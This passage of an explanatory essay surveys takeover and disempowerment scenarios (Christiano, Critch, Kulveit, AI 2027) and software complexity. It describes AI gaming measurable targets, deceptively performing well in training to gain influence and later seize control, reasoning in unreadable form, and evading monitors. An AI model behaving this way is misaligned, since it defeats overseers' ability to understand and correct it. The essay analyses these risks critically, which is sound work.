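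His last worry is that science itself will settle for answers without explanations. He cites a researcher who was unsure what his job meant after AlphaFold, an AI system, beat human experts at predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million of them, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This debt looks worth taking on, because biologists can test a prediction in the laboratory before relying on it. Zittrain would probably agree, since he thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

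Zittrain predicted that people would build models into larger systems and then forget about them. This is hard to check because nobody keeps track of the forgotten models. He proposes a public balance sheet of the places where society relies on unexplained answers, with important models and data kept where researchers can study them. It would be hard to compile, given that OpenAI had trouble finding all the running copies of its own models.

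### When the engineers leave

In *The collapse of complex software*, the software engineer Nolan Lawson (2022) bases his prediction about software on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's 1988 argument that societies such as Rome kept adding layers of organisation until each new layer used more resources than it brought in, and then collapsed into something simpler. Lawson sees the same pattern in large companies. Nobody fully understands the old system, as Weizenbaum had complained 50 years earlier, and every attempt to fix it adds more parts. Eventually new managers throw it away and start again.

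Lawson thought companies could sustain this only because the industry had been growing for nearly two decades and they could keep hiring. If they had to shrink, the same systems might become impossible to maintain, and the only option might be to simplify them quickly and permanently.

Within months, technology companies began to shrink. They laid off hundreds of thousands of people in 2022 and 2023, and Elon Musk cut Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. In March 2023, one engineer's change briefly broke links and images across the site. But Twitter didn't collapse, and neither did the industry's other large systems. One of Lawson's readers had described the likely outcome better than he did, writing that a company that cuts a team from 100 engineers to 30 tells them to just keep the system running, so they add less to it. Other readers mentioned the telephone network and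 the airline reservation system SABRE, which had survived for about 50 years.

A few years may be too short to refute Lawson, since Naur thought that even a dead program could keep running for years. Companies can now also replace some of the missing engineers with coding agents, which Lawson didn't consider. Agents may postpone the collapse he feared, or let the systems grow even further beyond what the remaining staff can understand.

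### What abstraction can hide

Lawson's readers also defended complexity. One, who was programming a robot to walk over rough ground, explained that the part that plans the route doesn't depend on whether its distances come from two cameras or a laser scanner, so each part can stay simple. Programmers call this abstraction, and nobody could write large programs without it. The short post *Is software complexity growing over our heads?* also defends abstraction, but includes two quotations that show its limits.

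Gerald Sussman explains why MIT replaced a famous programming course. In 1980, he says, good programmers built things from small parts they understood completely. Later they had to do "basic science" on other people's code, feeding it different inputs to see what happened. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, objects that people can't make software dependable if they don't understand it.

Lamport's claim is too strong as a general rule, since doctors relied on aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked. But the human body changes little from year to year, while a software library may change every month, so experiments on last month's version don't establish what this month's will do.

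Abstraction works when somebody can say what a part does and the part keeps doing it. A programmer who uses a sorting routine gets a sorted list and needn't know how. Nobody can describe an image classifier so simply, because "it names the object in the picture" was false for the altered picture of a cat. The description may also leave out a link to another part, such as the one that let a stalled log slow every command in the case from the SNAFUcatchers workshop. Abstraction also lets one person ignore how a part works only as long as somebody else can repair it.

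### Getting what you can measure

AI researchers have extended these worries from software to whole societies. In one of the best-known scenarios, *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. AI makes trial and error much more powerful by trying far more strategies, but helps less with goals that are hard to measure.

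Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 600 of them. Preventing 100 crimes cuts reports by about 60. Discouraging victims, so that they report 40 percent of crimes instead of 60, cuts reports by 200. A system that the city scores on reported crime will tend to find the second method, and the city will look safer.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures also becomes too complicated, so they hand it over to trial and error and lose their understanding. They carry on because there is no clear moment when things go wrong, many of them really are getting richer, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

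Nothing in this half of the scenario has hostile aims, but in the other half some systems seek influence for themselves. Training may not remove these systems, because doing well in training is a good way for them to gain influence. They behave usefully until a war or another shock lets them take control.

The first step already happens on a small scale. The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their merged pull requests, which are much easier to measure than software quality. But its managers could change the target whenever they liked, and outsiders could study the results. The scenario requires such correction to fail everywhere for a long time. Christiano didn't think this was the most likely future, and said in the discussion below his post that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. In a talk, *How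 Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely dangers would arise in a world where very few people understand the most important fields.

### Companies that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, described companies that gradually stop needing people. In one version of the story, engineers use coding assistants to automate most of their own jobs, and companies that don't do the same fall behind. The automated companies then trade mostly with one another, forming a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it.

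Critch tells the story four times, changing who automates first each time, because he thinks the order hardly matters. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and someone else can take the lead without changing where they end up. Fixing or shutting down one company would therefore achieve little while competition pushed the rest in the same direction.

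People stop understanding the production web when they can no longer audit its companies. In one version, the companies adopt digital currencies that leave no useful trail for auditors. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, so stricter countries relax theirs. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Cheap goods make harm hard to prove in court, and by the time people want to stop the companies, people depend on them for food and shelter. Without malice, the companies eventually use up the water, farmland and oxygen that people need.

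Christiano found this hard to believe if each company's AI was doing what its owners wanted. He asked why an automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, or put as much effort into securing oxygen as into building factories.

Critch replied that the board would have told it not to. Regular meetings with people slow a company down, so a board that fears its competitors asks for fewer of them. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree. The scenario is at least psychologically plausible, since experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer individual steps, though they interrupt it more often.

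Critch also argued that almost perfect obedience isn't enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it matters only if small errors build up and nobody corrects them, and he and Christiano disagreed about whether that would happen.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Even if machines behave well, people might lose influence because institutions no longer need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives people some power over both. In some states that live on oil revenue, the government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

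In this account, people lose understanding gradually. Each time a machine replaces someone because it does the job better, that person loses some knowledge of the institution and some influence over it. People allow this because each replacement benefits whoever makes the decision. The losses also reinforce one another, because people who matter less to the economy have less money and power to make the state protect them. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that the machines seek power or coordinate against anyone.

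The account is difficult to test because it predicts the direction of change but not the speed. The oil states are suggestive evidence, but many had weak institutions before they found oil, and Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is much easier to test. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. People begin to lose their understanding of the company's AI systems in March 2027, when the systems start reasoning in strings of numbers instead of words because this is more efficient. By the summer, most of the company's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully. In September, 300,000 copies of a new system work at about 50 times human speed, so they do roughly a year of work every week.

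Researchers then find evidence that this system is working against them and has developed its own goals. This part of the scenario does depend on something like hostile aims. A committee has to decide whether to keep using the system, knowing that a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one ending, the committee continues, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down, and the company goes back to systems that reason in words people can read.

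Unlike Forster, Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave dates, causes and numbers for the events in their story. For example, they forecast that coding agents would score 85 percent on a version of SWE-bench by the middle of 2025, but the best published scores that summer were about 75 percent. In February 2026, they graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If the whole story unfolded at that pace, the events of September 2027 would happen around the end of 2028.

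But the pace of progress doesn't test the scenario's claims about oversight. AI could improve on schedule while people still read its reasoning and stopped it when necessary, or it could improve slowly while they lost track of it. Researchers could test those claims more directly by checking whether companies deploy systems whose reasoning people can't read, how often monitors catch deliberately planted misbehaviour, and what managers do after a serious warning.

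The attack on Hugging Face provides a little evidence of this kind. The agents' records were readable, but they were so long that METR's investigators needed AI to analyse them. People may therefore lose the ability to follow these systems because there is too much to read, before the systems stop using words. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI's staff were thinking about China when they let the test continue after the alert in June.

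The individual steps in the story are more useful than its ending. The dates and numbers don't make the whole story likely, and Christiano acknowledged in his post that any precise picture of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

### Would anyone correct the course?

Most critics of these scenarios accept that competition can push people to give up control, but doubt that people would let this continue. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such risks about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also questions whether people would be unable to deal with the problems as they emerged, and whether handing over decisions is bad, since a trustworthy AI might make them better than selfish or incompetent people do.

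Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed Christiano's post with him in 2019, made a similar argument. He thought people with fairly reliable AI would quickly use it to build better AI and to undo earlier mistakes, such as social media feeds designed to maximise clicks. He expected them either to regain control or to lose nearly all of it, rather than go through the long, confused decline that Christiano described.

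Past events support both sides. The trading halts that US regulators introduced after the 2010 crash are the kind of correction the critics expect. But the regulators' rule on brokers' risk controls didn't prevent Knight's losses, and the European Union postponed its human oversight requirements before they took effect. Competition may have contributed to that delay, but the technical standards companies needed in order to comply also weren't ready.

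Supporters of the gradual disempowerment argument have replied that these objections are too vague about who "people" are. Somebody in particular has to ask the AI for a warning, believe it and have the power to act. An honest AI might tell citizens that their government needs drastic reform but refuse to help them force it to change. Another reply is that checking whether an AI is trustworthy will remain expensive, even if it is, so teams that skip the checks can overtake those that don't.

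How serious this is depends largely on how much the checks slow a company's growth. Suppose a company that checks nothing grows by 20 percent a year. If careful checks reduce the growth of a competitor of the same size to 19 percent, the competitor will still be 92 percent as large after ten years, and its customers may well think the extra safety is worth it. If they reduce its growth to 10 percent, it will be only 42 percent as large, and it will be under strong pressure to stop checking unless a law requires its rivals to check too.
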